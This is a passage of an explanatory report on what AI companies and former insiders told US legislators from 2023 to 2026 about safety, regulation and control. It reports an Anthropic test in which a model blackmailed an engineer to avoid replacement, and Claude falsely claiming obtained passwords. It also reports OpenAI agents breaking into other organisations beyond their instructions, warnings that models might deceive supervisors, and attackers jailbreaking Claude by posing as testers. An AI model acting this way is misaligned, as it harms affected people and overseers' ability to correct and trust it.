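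The first answer changed the promise OpenAI had made in 2023, which was to devote the 20% to superintelligence alignment. "Safety efforts across the whole company" could also include teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes, which is useful but does little to solve the problem the team was set up to work on. OpenAI could have met the new commitment without doing any research on superintelligence.

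The promise of early access was easier to check. The Institute had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before the September hearing. When Senator Alex Padilla asked about them, Toner called the arrangement a great step in principle but said its success would depend on when testers got access and to what. Mitchell welcomed it because independent testers could hold companies accountable for misleading statements about how well their technology works.

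### William Saunders

Saunders had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team, and Leike had been his manager for much of that time. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said it was plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", though he acknowledged that significant gaps remained. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

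Saunders's main evidence was OpenAI's newest model, o1, which the company had announced a few days earlier. He had trained for years as a teenager for an international programming competition, and he said OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal.

Saunders overstated what the model could do in September 2024. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of o1 with extra training in programming ranked around the 49th percentile under the contest's rules and passed the gold-medal threshold only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. He was right about the direction of progress, and an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score within the normal limits in August 2025.

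He also said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI itself had found this. He concluded that developers might miss such an ability without rigorous testing. OpenAI had pioneered some of this testing, he said, but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

When Blumenthal asked whether employees' incentives favoured safety, Saunders said that, in his experience, OpenAI often told customers it would ship by a certain date and only then decided how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. He said its goal of "maintaining research velocity" also made it reluctant to adopt secure systems that would slow researchers down.

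Saunders was most specific about security. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He didn't claim that anyone had done so. Theft would be a safety risk as well as a commercial loss, because a thief could remove the model's safety training and run it without monitoring.

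On alignment, he told the senators that "no one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled". His reasons were similar to those in OpenAI's July 2023 admission, but he added that a system might manipulate its supervisors or hide its misbehaviour until after release. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to find better methods, but he called it terrifying that its members had to figure things out as they went along when the possible harm was catastrophic.

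Saunders expected OpenAI to say that it was improving, but he and other former employees doubted that it would be ready in time. Asked about Leike's departure, he said that to be ready, the company would need to keep a dangerous model from being stolen before anyone understood it. It would also need a way to release a model that most people wanted for harmless things but that could help someone build a biological weapon, even though every existing model could be jailbroken. Finally, it would need a way to deal with models smarter than the people supervising them.

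He resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He wanted outsiders to test AI systems before and after release and share the results, and an independent body to oversee the companies. He did not tell the senators to stop AI development, and said he believed people could work out how to make the technology safe.

### Helen Toner

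Toner (2024), *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, focused on the difference between how people talk about AGI inside the companies and how they talk about it in Washington. Toner said policymakers often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while the companies' scientists and engineers treated it as an entirely serious goal. She said many of them thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of the same people, she said, believed that succeeding could be incredibly dangerous and could even cause human extinction.

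Some of Toner's evidence of what leaders believed came from remarks they had made in public. Altman had said that in the bad case it was "lights out for all of us", and Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. But podcast remarks reach a different audience from sworn testimony, and neither man gave the senators a statement as stark as the one Toner quoted. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that his worst fear was "significant harm to the world", and Amodei had told it that the long-term risks were "at least potentially real".

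Toner said the science of measuring and managing AI's risks was extremely immature. She described reinforcement learning that makes a chatbot less likely to say forbidden things as one of several "bandaids" that were unlikely to hold as systems got smarter. Companies argued that this immaturity made regulation premature. Toner countered that the same companies kept building more capable systems without the science.

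Like Saunders, she described companies that set the launch date and then fitted in as much safety work as they could. She compared this to planning a rocket launch the same way. She wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind, and she gave two examples that journalists had already reported. The first involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models. In the board's early days, she said, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. The second was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. Some people inside the company had raised concerns that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments before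 the launch. Toner had left six months earlier, so she knew of this only from others.

Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said she had "serious concerns" if its most aggressive predictions of progress were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. She also told the senators that people at several companies had told her, in effect, that they wanted outside rules to help them slow down. Senators cannot check anonymous remarks like these, but they fit Amodei's written suggestion in 2023 that a slowdown might be necessary.

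### Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris

Mitchell and Harris worried mostly about harm that was already happening. Their evidence came from other companies, which made them useful witnesses on whether OpenAI's problems were unique to OpenAI.

Mitchell (2024), *Written Testimony*, describes a system she built around 2015 to caption photographs. Given pictures of a huge oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people, it generated comments about how great the pictures were. Most of the photographs in its training data had cheerful captions. Mitchell wanted developers to find out systematically which training data produces which behaviour. She told Padilla that AI developers had no equivalent of a cook's knowledge of what another egg does to a cake.

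This led Mitchell to question an argument that Altman and Amodei had both made to the Senate, that developers can learn some of what a model does only by releasing it. She wrote that people claim nobody can predict AI's behaviour, and so companies must try it on the public, partly because they overlook those who are good at foresight. She offered a chart for developers to fill in before release, listing intended and unintended users, the people affected, and the settings where the system might be used.

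She also thought a system was most likely to behave catastrophically, for example by activating weapons while giving deceptive explanations, if its training data contained similar material. This view is more optimistic than Saunders's, since developers can inspect and change the data. But she acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things that have no counterpart in their data. A system that learns through trial and error to please its supervisors might learn to deceive them without examples of deception in its data.

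She wrote that Google rewarded launches with promotions and pay rises. She had responded by inventing model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended use and its results for different groups of people, partly because staff could launch them. She told Blumenthal that safety teams were helpful to companies "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that managers usually left these teams out of the room when making critical decisions. A company can therefore describe its safety team accurately and still mislead a legislator about how much influence the team has.

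Harris gave a similar account of Meta, where he had worked from 2018 to 2023 on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams. Neither team still existed by the time he testified. Early on, an acquaintance had told him that such work was bad for a career because success meant nothing happened, which was hard to put in a performance review.

Harris argued that voluntary restraint fails because competitors take advantage of it. In 2018 Facebook began showing fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. It lost users to TikTok, and Meta later fought to win them back with similar videos. Harris also said companies had made very little clear progress on the promises they made at the White House in 2023.

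He also said he had seen lobbyists in the California legislature try to replace "shall" with "may" in bills at the last minute. He attached a sample of chief executives' many calls for regulation to his statement, and joked that their lobbyists were perhaps still running on an old version of the operating system.

Harris did not accuse OpenAI by name, but a few weeks earlier the company had opposed a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. It argued that the federal government should set such rules, which is consistent with Altman's request to Congress for licensing, but this position left the public with neither state nor federal rules in the meantime.

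### How the insiders' evidence compares with the 2023 testimony

None of the four witnesses raised Altman's Senate testimony unprompted, but Hawley asked Toner about it. He read her part of Altman's sworn statement from May 2023, including the claim that OpenAI gets "detailed reviews and independent audits" from outside experts before each release, and asked whether that was accurate in her experience.

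According to Hendrix's transcript, Toner said, "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way." She then said that the real questions were how much was enough, who decided, and what incentives drove the decision. A company has to put a commitment into words and then make many small choices about what those words require. A safety team might help from the start of a project, or it might get the finished product a couple of weeks before the deadline.

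Toner, one of Altman's best-informed critics, had an easy opportunity to call his testimony false and declined it. She was generous about the audits, since the public documents on GPT-4 don't describe any, but Hawley did not ask her about them separately. She also described a weakness in much of the testimony, how a witness can accurately list everything a company does without telling legislators whether any of it is sufficient.

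Saunders came closest to contradicting Altman directly, over security. Altman had written that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls", including controls against staff who might take a model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and Saunders left in February 2024, so the vulnerabilities he said had exposed the model must have existed at some point in those 18 months. Altman testified in the middle of that period. Saunders gave no dates, however, and a company can have strict rules that its software fails to enforce, so both men could have been honest.

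A security breach gave another reason to doubt Altman's reassurance. According to press reports in July 2024, a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The company told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Altman and Saunders also gave conflicting accounts of testing. Altman had told Senator Coons that a model had to meet a safety bar before release. Saunders said that OpenAI often chose the release date first and that the date determined how much safety work it did. The accounts conflict on the company's usual practice, though perhaps not on GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for more than six months.

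In a written answer in June 2023, Altman told the senators that a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. He was probably referring to the Deployment Safety Board. He did not mention that Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, had already ignored the review procedure in its India launch. Toner placed that breach during the planning for GPT-4's launch, which was before Altman's answer.

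The table sets out the main points. Amodei and Dally are included because the witnesses' evidence bears on what they had said too.

| Subject | Company testimony, 2023 | Insiders, 2024 | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Altman: strict internal controls | Saunders: hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Close to a direct contradiction |
| Release decisions | Altman: a model must meet a safety bar | Saunders: the release date comes first | Direct contradiction about usual practice |
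| Testing and review | Altman: extensive testing, outside reviews and audits | Toner: possible to describe it accurately that way | She disputes whether it is enough |
| Science of testing | Amodei: in its infancy | Toner: extremely immature | They agree |
| Control of AGI | Altman: not addressed directly; Dally: uncontrollable AGI is science fiction | Saunders: no one knows how to ensure it | Fills a gap in Altman's account; contradicts Dally |
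| Governance | Altman: the nonprofit structure keeps OpenAI to its mission | Toner: internal guardrails are fragile when money is involved | Legal power against its use in practice |

Toner testified about governance as a former member of OpenAI's board. She was on the board when Altman cited its power to senators as a reason for trust, and she lost her seat after it briefly dismissed him in November 2023. Hawley reminded her that she had said publicly earlier in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and she did not repeat the accusation under oath.

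The public record of the hearing doesn't establish that the accusation is true. If it is, it is more serious than anything else said about governance that day, because directors cannot act on dangers they don't know about.

### OpenAI's response and the limits of insider evidence

OpenAI had no witness at the hearing to answer these claims, but it had already made part of its case in Kwon's letter. On 16 September, the day before the hearing, it also announced that its board's safety and security committee would become independent of management. The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, would have the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

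That improved on the informal process Altman had described in 2023 and, at least on paper, addressed Saunders's complaint about release dates. Toner's experience suggests a harder test would come if the committee delayed a product that investors and most employees wanted released.

The witnesses' knowledge was also limited. Saunders knew his own research team well and could describe security flaws he had seen, but he didn't approve releases. Toner saw decisions at board level but was still bound by confidentiality, so her examples came from press reports. Saunders also got an important detail wrong about a model that OpenAI announced after he left.

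The witnesses' inside knowledge was also getting old. Toner had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier, Saunders had left the company seven months earlier, and Mitchell had left Google in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A company can fix a security hole in seven months, but it probably can't change its incentives in that time. Any legislature that relies on former staff will have this problem. Former staff who had left more recently testified in New York in October 2026.

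All four witnesses also had reasons to want others to think they had been right to leave or object, and Toner had lost a public fight with Altman. Blumenthal introduced them as people of conscience, and he and Hawley had already written a framework for a law, which they hoped the hearing would help. The panel included no employees who thought OpenAI was behaving responsibly. But former staff who criticise a rich company risk losing money and references and being sued, while the executives who testified in 2023 had stood to gain from reassuring the Senate.

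Saunders and Toner, who held different positions at OpenAI, both described release dates that squeezed safety work. Mitchell described the same pressure at Google years earlier. Their agreement is some evidence of the problem, but the accounts are not independent, because people who worry about AI safety know each other and read the same reports. Internal test schedules and release approvals would settle the matter, but Congress did not obtain them at this hearing.

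### Which of their forecasts can be checked

Saunders said only that AGI was plausible within three years of the hearing, a period that ends in September 2027, so his forecast is still open. At the end of the hearing, he also estimated "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. He seemed to be describing what he had thought when he decided to leave OpenAI, in which case that period ends in early 2027. A safe outcome won't show he was wrong, since he thought it more likely than not.

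Toner reported other people's timelines for AGI and said she did not know how long there was to prepare. The shortest, one year, has passed without a system that meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, and the longer ones have not yet run out.

She also said that China was far from overtaking the United States in AI, and that the fear that it would served as an all-purpose excuse not to regulate. Two years later, American companies still lead at the frontier. Her claim about how companies would use that fear was tested sooner, when their executives returned to the Senate in May 2025.

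OpenAI's readiness for dangerous models is easier to judge. Saunders gave two examples of models he said the company was unprepared for, one that could help novices make biological weapons and one that could carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. In July 2025, ten months after he testified, OpenAI put stricter safeguards against biological weapons on a released model. It therefore had some safeguards ready in time for that danger, though nobody outside the company can say how effective they would have been.

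On cyberattacks, Saunders's doubts look better founded. OpenAI's agents carried out break-ins in 2026 that, while not the catastrophe he feared, showed how slowly the company could detect an intrusion. It took more than a month to learn that one of the agents had got into Medicare's statistics.

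## How did company testimony change in 2025?

In September 2024 Helen Toner told senators that the fear of losing to China served as an excuse not to regulate AI. Republicans had since taken control of the Senate when, on 8 May 2025, the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, held a hearing on competition with China called "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman testified again, alongside Brad Smith of Microsoft and the chief executives of the chip designer AMD, Lisa Su, and of CoreWeave, Michael Intrator, whose company rents out computing power for AI.

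The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Cruz opened the hearing by presenting a choice between America's "entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies". He complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had prepared the way for audits, risk assessments and certifications, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. He did not name anyone, but one of the witnesses at the hearing had asked the Senate for independent audits and licences two years earlier.

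Altman put aside his prepared remarks, saying Cruz had inspired him. He talked about learning to program in the attic of his family's house in St. Louis and told the committee, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

### The two written statements

Altman's 2025 written statement fills about two pages of the printed record, compared with thirteen in 2023. Much of the earlier statement was about how OpenAI had made GPT-4 safer. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) has three sentences on safety. Altman wrote that AGI would not reach its potential "unless it's safe" and that the abilities that help scientists would also create new risks. He added, "That's why we red-team relentlessly and lead the industry in transparency."

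| Theme | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Six months of work on GPT-4, with training methods and refusal rates | Three sentences, without figures |
| Outside testing | Expert red teamers and a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center | Not mentioned |
| Regulation | Government should consider licensing or registration above a threshold of capabilities | Not mentioned |
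| Other countries | Partners in global licensing and perhaps in joint oversight | Customers and investors for American AI, which must prevail over an "authoritarian" version |
| Infrastructure | Not among his proposals | "Infrastructure is destiny", with a $500 billion building project called Stargate |
| Company structure | Nonprofit control and capped profits as reasons for trust | OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be" |

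The 2025 statement doesn't contain the word "alignment". It doesn't name China either, but China was clearly the authoritarian country he meant.

Altman's 2025 forecast for AGI makes the omissions harder to understand. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He defined AGI loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In 2023 he had told Senator Hirono that licences were for systems on the way to AGI. If AGI was less than four years away, the systems he had wanted to license were arriving, yet he no longer mentioned licences.

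He also set out three principles of how AI improves:

- A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore means multiplying the resources again. If one step costs ten times as much computing, the next costs a hundred times the original amount.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
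- The time AI needs to beat people at a new benchmark has shrunk from about 20 years to one or two.

Altman used the first principle to explain why the country needed so many chips and power stations, since he believed that the value of each extra step rises faster than its cost. He drew no conclusions about safety from any of the principles, though they matter for it. The second implies that a hazardous ability that costs $1,000 to use this year will cost $10 in two years, so a high price offers only temporary protection. The third implies that testers have less and less time before a model becomes too capable for their tests.

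He also told the senators to expect AI agents in 2025 that could book doctors' appointments and help run a business. In 2023 he had said that OpenAI could not foresee every failure largely because its systems were "still human-directed". Agents need less direction, so his discussion of them was a natural place to address control, but he wrote only that there would be "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm".

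### "Disastrous"

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness for a yes or no on whether the country needed NIST, the government's measurement agency, to set standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes.

Cantwell's examples of standards were HTTP, HTML and TCP/IP, the common rules computers use to communicate over the internet, though people have quoted Altman's answer as a rejection of safety standards. Altman later told Senator Ben Ray Luján that he expected the industry to discover a new protocol as important as HTTP, and that official adoption could help after that. His answer to Cantwell therefore shows that he wanted companies to write technical standards first, but it is much weaker evidence of his view on whether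 a government body should decide how safe a model has to be.

Cruz then said that standards were often a code word for regulations, and that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful models, would have created something like a state licensing office for AI. He asked "how harmful would it be to winning the race for AI" if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", according to Cristiano Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025). "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

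The question had several problems. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care, but not to get approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act doesn't require prior approval for general-purpose models either. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it, though Cruz said it had been overwhelmingly defeated. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, pointed out minutes later that nobody on his side was proposing prior approval. Altman's own 2023 plan was the closest any witness had come to proposing it to the Senate.

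Altman's reasons mostly concerned copyright and construction rather than safety reviews. He said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that America would lose if rules prevented companies from training on data that foreign rivals could use, or from building chips and data centres at home. He came closer to the subject of safety reviews when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI's staff joked about launching new features that were "not available in the EU" because of the long process there, and that European users would fall months behind people elsewhere.

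Altman said that America was ahead of China by "not a huge amount of time". Schmitt put the gap in language models at two to six months, and Senator Cynthia Lummis put it at about six. A six-month approval process could use up that whole lead, at least for released products. But a company can train its next model while a regulator examines the last one, so delaying a release would not delay research by the same amount. OpenAI had also chosen to hold GPT-4 back for more than six months, and the model still led the world when it came out.

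The other witnesses supported Altman. Smith warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", although in September 2023 he had called licensing "indispensable" in some cases. His position had changed less than Altman's, since at the end of the hearing he said the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

### What he said about safety when asked

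Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said, but he added that policy could easily go too far and that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works". He said people want products that are generally safe, and that they don't think about doing the safety testing themselves when they board an aeroplane. Schatz called this an excellent example. It was a strange choice for Altman, since passengers can be so relaxed partly because regulators must certify an airliner's design before it carries them.

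Senator John Hickenlooper asked whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders could help check a company's own tests. Altman said that external testers were "a critical part of that process" and had found many things to improve. He said he was proud of OpenAI's safety record, though it was not perfect. Smith cited the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft share. Neither he nor any senator mentioned the launch in India that, according to Toner, had gone ahead without the board's approval.

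No senator asked Altman directly about losing control of an AI system. Senator Tim Sheehy joked that he could stop worrying about "Terminator and Skynet" with the four witnesses in charge. Senator John Fetterman came closest when he asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will begin to improve itself faster than people can follow. Altman said he felt small next to the technology. He said the tools would be capable of things "we can't quite wrap our heads around" and would help create their own successors. He called this "tremendously exciting" but said people had to approach it "with humility and some caution".

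Altman didn't say what the caution would consist of. If AI systems help build the next ones, a fault in one system's goals could pass to its successors, and people would be less likely to notice it. In 2023 he had at least said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world, but two years later he described a more powerful technology in warmer terms.

The written answers added little, although nine senators sent questions this time, against four in 2023. Altman's replies take up about ten pages of the Senate Commerce Committee's record, many of them pointing to OpenAI's website. Schatz asked two similar questions about earlier promises:

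- Did OpenAI maintain the safety commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024? Altman said that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them.
- Did it maintain the voluntary commitments it made under President Biden? Altman said that OpenAI "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology".

A company that still kept the Biden commitments could have said yes. Altman may have wanted to avoid endorsing the previous president's policy in front of the new one, or OpenAI may have wanted more freedom, but Schatz couldn't tell which from the wording. Senator Edward Markey got an even less useful reply when he asked what the company was doing about hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. Altman wrote that OpenAI had usage policies to protect against harm, but such policies govern what customers may do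 with a model and can't stop it from inventing facts.

Schatz asked whether ensuring thorough testing was one of the board of directors' core responsibilities. Altman wrote that the board's safety and security committee receives briefings on safety evaluations and oversees major releases, but he did not answer yes.

### Did Altman oppose all regulation?

In his defense, he supported some regulation. He told Sheehy that there would of course be rules and "some guardrails". When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether a risk-based approach was the best way to regulate, he said it made a lot of sense to him. He also told Lummis that a single federal framework with a "light touch" would be fine. He said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, but a person can oppose that and still want companies to test their models, publish the results and pay for the harm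 they cause.

Some of the criticism missed this distinction between government approval and testing. Lima-Strong wrote in the summary above the transcript that Altman rejected proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems before rolling them out". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, asked in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* whether OpenAI therefore planned to release systems without vetting them. But Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman had told Hickenlooper that testing was essential.

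The defence covers only part of the change, though. A licence that an agency grants, and can withdraw, is a form of prior approval. Altman had also told Senator Kennedy in 2023 that the law should include tests a model has to pass before release. He now took the opposite side on both points. He said he supported other kinds of regulation but didn't name any safety rule that Congress should pass. Mowshowitz thought that Altman's phrase "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" meant no regulation in practice. The transcript isn't enough to prove or disprove this, because no senator asked Altman for an example.

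### Why the message changed

The setting explains some of the change. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted that Altman had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023, when senators wanted to discuss it, and that the 2025 hearing was about geopolitics from the start. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* attributed the shift to a new party in power, an administration opposed to regulation, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models had startled investors that January. It added that even safety campaigners had begun to make their arguments in terms of national security.

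The questions senators asked explain only part of the change, which started well before Republicans took over the Senate. Altman's letter of June 2023 left out the licensing agency he had proposed in his first testimony five weeks earlier. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was president and Democrats ran the Senate. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI already held the position Altman described in answer to Cruz's question.

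Chinese competition is a weaker explanation than it looks. Altman had already warned the Senate about China in 2023, in the same hour that he asked for licences. When Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was, Altman said, "Not a huge deal." He expected more good models from China, but thought the real danger would be a Chinese app replacing ChatGPT as people's default, and he saw no sign of that. If DeepSeek had not alarmed him, it's hard to see why it would have reversed his view of licensing. Toner's charge fits this hearing fairly well, although Cruz used the argument more eagerly than Altman did.

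Commercial interest explains more of the change. The licences Altman proposed in 2023 would have applied only to later models. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's staff worked in sales, and a rule on new models would have delayed products the company was about to sell. Licensing had also lost some of its benefit to OpenAI. Critics had said that a licence would protect the company from smaller rivals, but an American licence couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its models for anyone to download. When Altman said that America had to win on products, he admitted that he was "talking my book", meaning arguing for his own investment.

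Altman may also have changed his mind. Two years of releases without a catastrophe could reasonably make someone less afraid of the technology and more afraid of clumsy rules. But he cited no experience that had taught him this and no new finding about how to control advanced systems. OpenAI had said in July 2023 that it had no method for controlling a superintelligence, and he did not tell the senators that it had found one. The business explanation, together with a committee that wanted to hear this message, is therefore more convincing.

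### Anthropic's witnesses in the House

Anthropic had no witness at the May hearing, but its testimony elsewhere shows that not all of the industry had gone silent about misaligned models. On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians", was as much about rivalry as the title of Cruz's hearing had been. Clark accepted that framing and said that America had to lead, with strict controls on chip exports. He also expected extremely powerful systems by about the end of 2026.

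Unlike Altman, he talked about what was wrong with his own company's product. That May, Anthropic had published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company. The researchers gave it emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement, so the 84% doesn't indicate how often this would happen in a real office. The test did show that a model trained to be helpful and harmless could act against the people running it when its goals were threatened.

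Clark told the committee that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries blackmail, and that companies that neglected safety would lose the race. The argument is well suited to a committee worried about China because it makes alignment part of winning. But it works only if a developer notices the fault and expects to suffer for it. A company that thinks it is six months ahead may decide to fix the fault later.

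Logan Graham, Anthropic's other witness that year, appeared on 17 December 2025 before two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee, whose leaders had first asked for Amodei. Anthropic had reported in November that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm running defensive tests, and had split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

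This was misuse by people, so Graham's evidence was mainly about product safety and cyber defence. Claude did not choose the targets or pursue goals of its own. Still, the case undermined the assumption in Altman's 2023 testimony that human direction keeps a system safe, because Claude was under human direction and worked for the attackers faster than human hackers could. According to Anthropic, Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

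Anthropic had softened its demands too. In 2023, Amodei asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release. In a June 2025 New York Times article, he asked only for a national rule requiring the leading developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. A company could comply by publishing a poor plan. By mid-2025, the companies had largely backed away from compulsory tests before release. They differed over whether anything should replace those tests, and in how much they told legislators about their models' faults.

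### The fight over state laws

The retreat mattered most in the dispute over whether states could make their own AI rules. At the end of the May hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other way of overriding state law. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Su and Intrator agreed with the federal approach. Smith called Cruz's example of the early internet a good one and said there were many details to settle.

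In his opening statement, Cruz said that Congress passed a ten-year ban on internet taxes in 1998, but the ban initially ran for three years and Congress kept renewing it. It stopped states from imposing certain taxes but left them free to punish fraud and protect consumers online, so it is a narrow precedent for stopping them from regulating a whole technology.

Earlier in the hearing Altman had told Lummis that a patchwork of state rules would be "quite bad", because he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of them. Intrator worried that a company might build an expensive data centre and then be unable to use it fully because of the state's laws. Both concerns are reasonable, since companies do waste money on conflicting rules, but no state yet had a law in force on the safety of frontier models. The patchwork consisted mostly of bills, and of narrower laws on matters such as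 faked images and automated hiring.

Days after the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year block on AI regulation by state and local governments to its part of the Republican budget bill. The text quoted by thezvi barred them from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, except laws that support AI. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the blocked laws, though Altman had asked for a single federal approach.

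A block on state regulation of AI models beginning in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, about six years after the latest date by which Altman expected AGI. If he was right, states would have been unable to regulate the models while the technology overtook people at many kinds of work, and would have had to rely on a Congress that had not yet passed a law on frontier safety.

Amodei opposed the ten-year block in the same New York Times article, calling it too blunt for a technology moving so quickly. He was willing to let a federal standard replace state laws, provided the standard came first. Anthropic and the block's supporters could both say they preferred national rules. They disagreed only about whether a federal standard had to come before state laws were blocked.

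The House passed the budget bill by one vote on 22 May. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the block on state AI laws as a condition on federal money, because provisions in a budget bill must concern the budget. A final compromise proposal would have shortened the block to five years. Republican governors, state attorneys general, and senators who wanted to preserve their states' child protection laws objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block.

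Supporters of a lighter federal approach continued to push for it. By September, Cruz had a plan for the "sandbox" he had promised at the May hearing. It would have let the White House's science director waive federal regulations on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). Later that month, California passed a law, with Anthropic's support, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had still not written the national standard that Altman said he wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI again asked for mandatory national rules after its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

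## What did the companies tell legislators in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI then found in its records that an unreleased model had got into Medicare's statistics in June. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

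Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or Medicare. In 2023, Altman had reassured senators partly by saying that AI systems were "still human-directed". After July, legislators could ask the companies about systems that had gone beyond their instructions.

### The message to Congress

In early June, before the break-in, Altman urged lawmakers in Washington to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch, according to people familiar with his message (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). This was almost the opposite of the licences he had proposed in 2023. He also wanted them to spend more on AI testing at the Commerce Department and to hire scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government their models for up to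 30 days of testing before full release.

Altman had opposed prior approval in May 2025 too, but now he also named something the government should do. This was useful because officials with classified knowledge of weapons may notice dangers that a company's staff would miss. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whether the testers see the model and what to do about any dangers they find.

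Altman returned to Washington at the end of July, about two weeks after the break-in. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he and Nvidia's chief executive were due to see Senator Mark Warner. On 29 July Altman told reporters he was "certainly" in favour of legislation on AI and cybersecurity, though he had not discussed particular bills with lawmakers (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). He thought it important that the federal government could test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to mandatory vetting.

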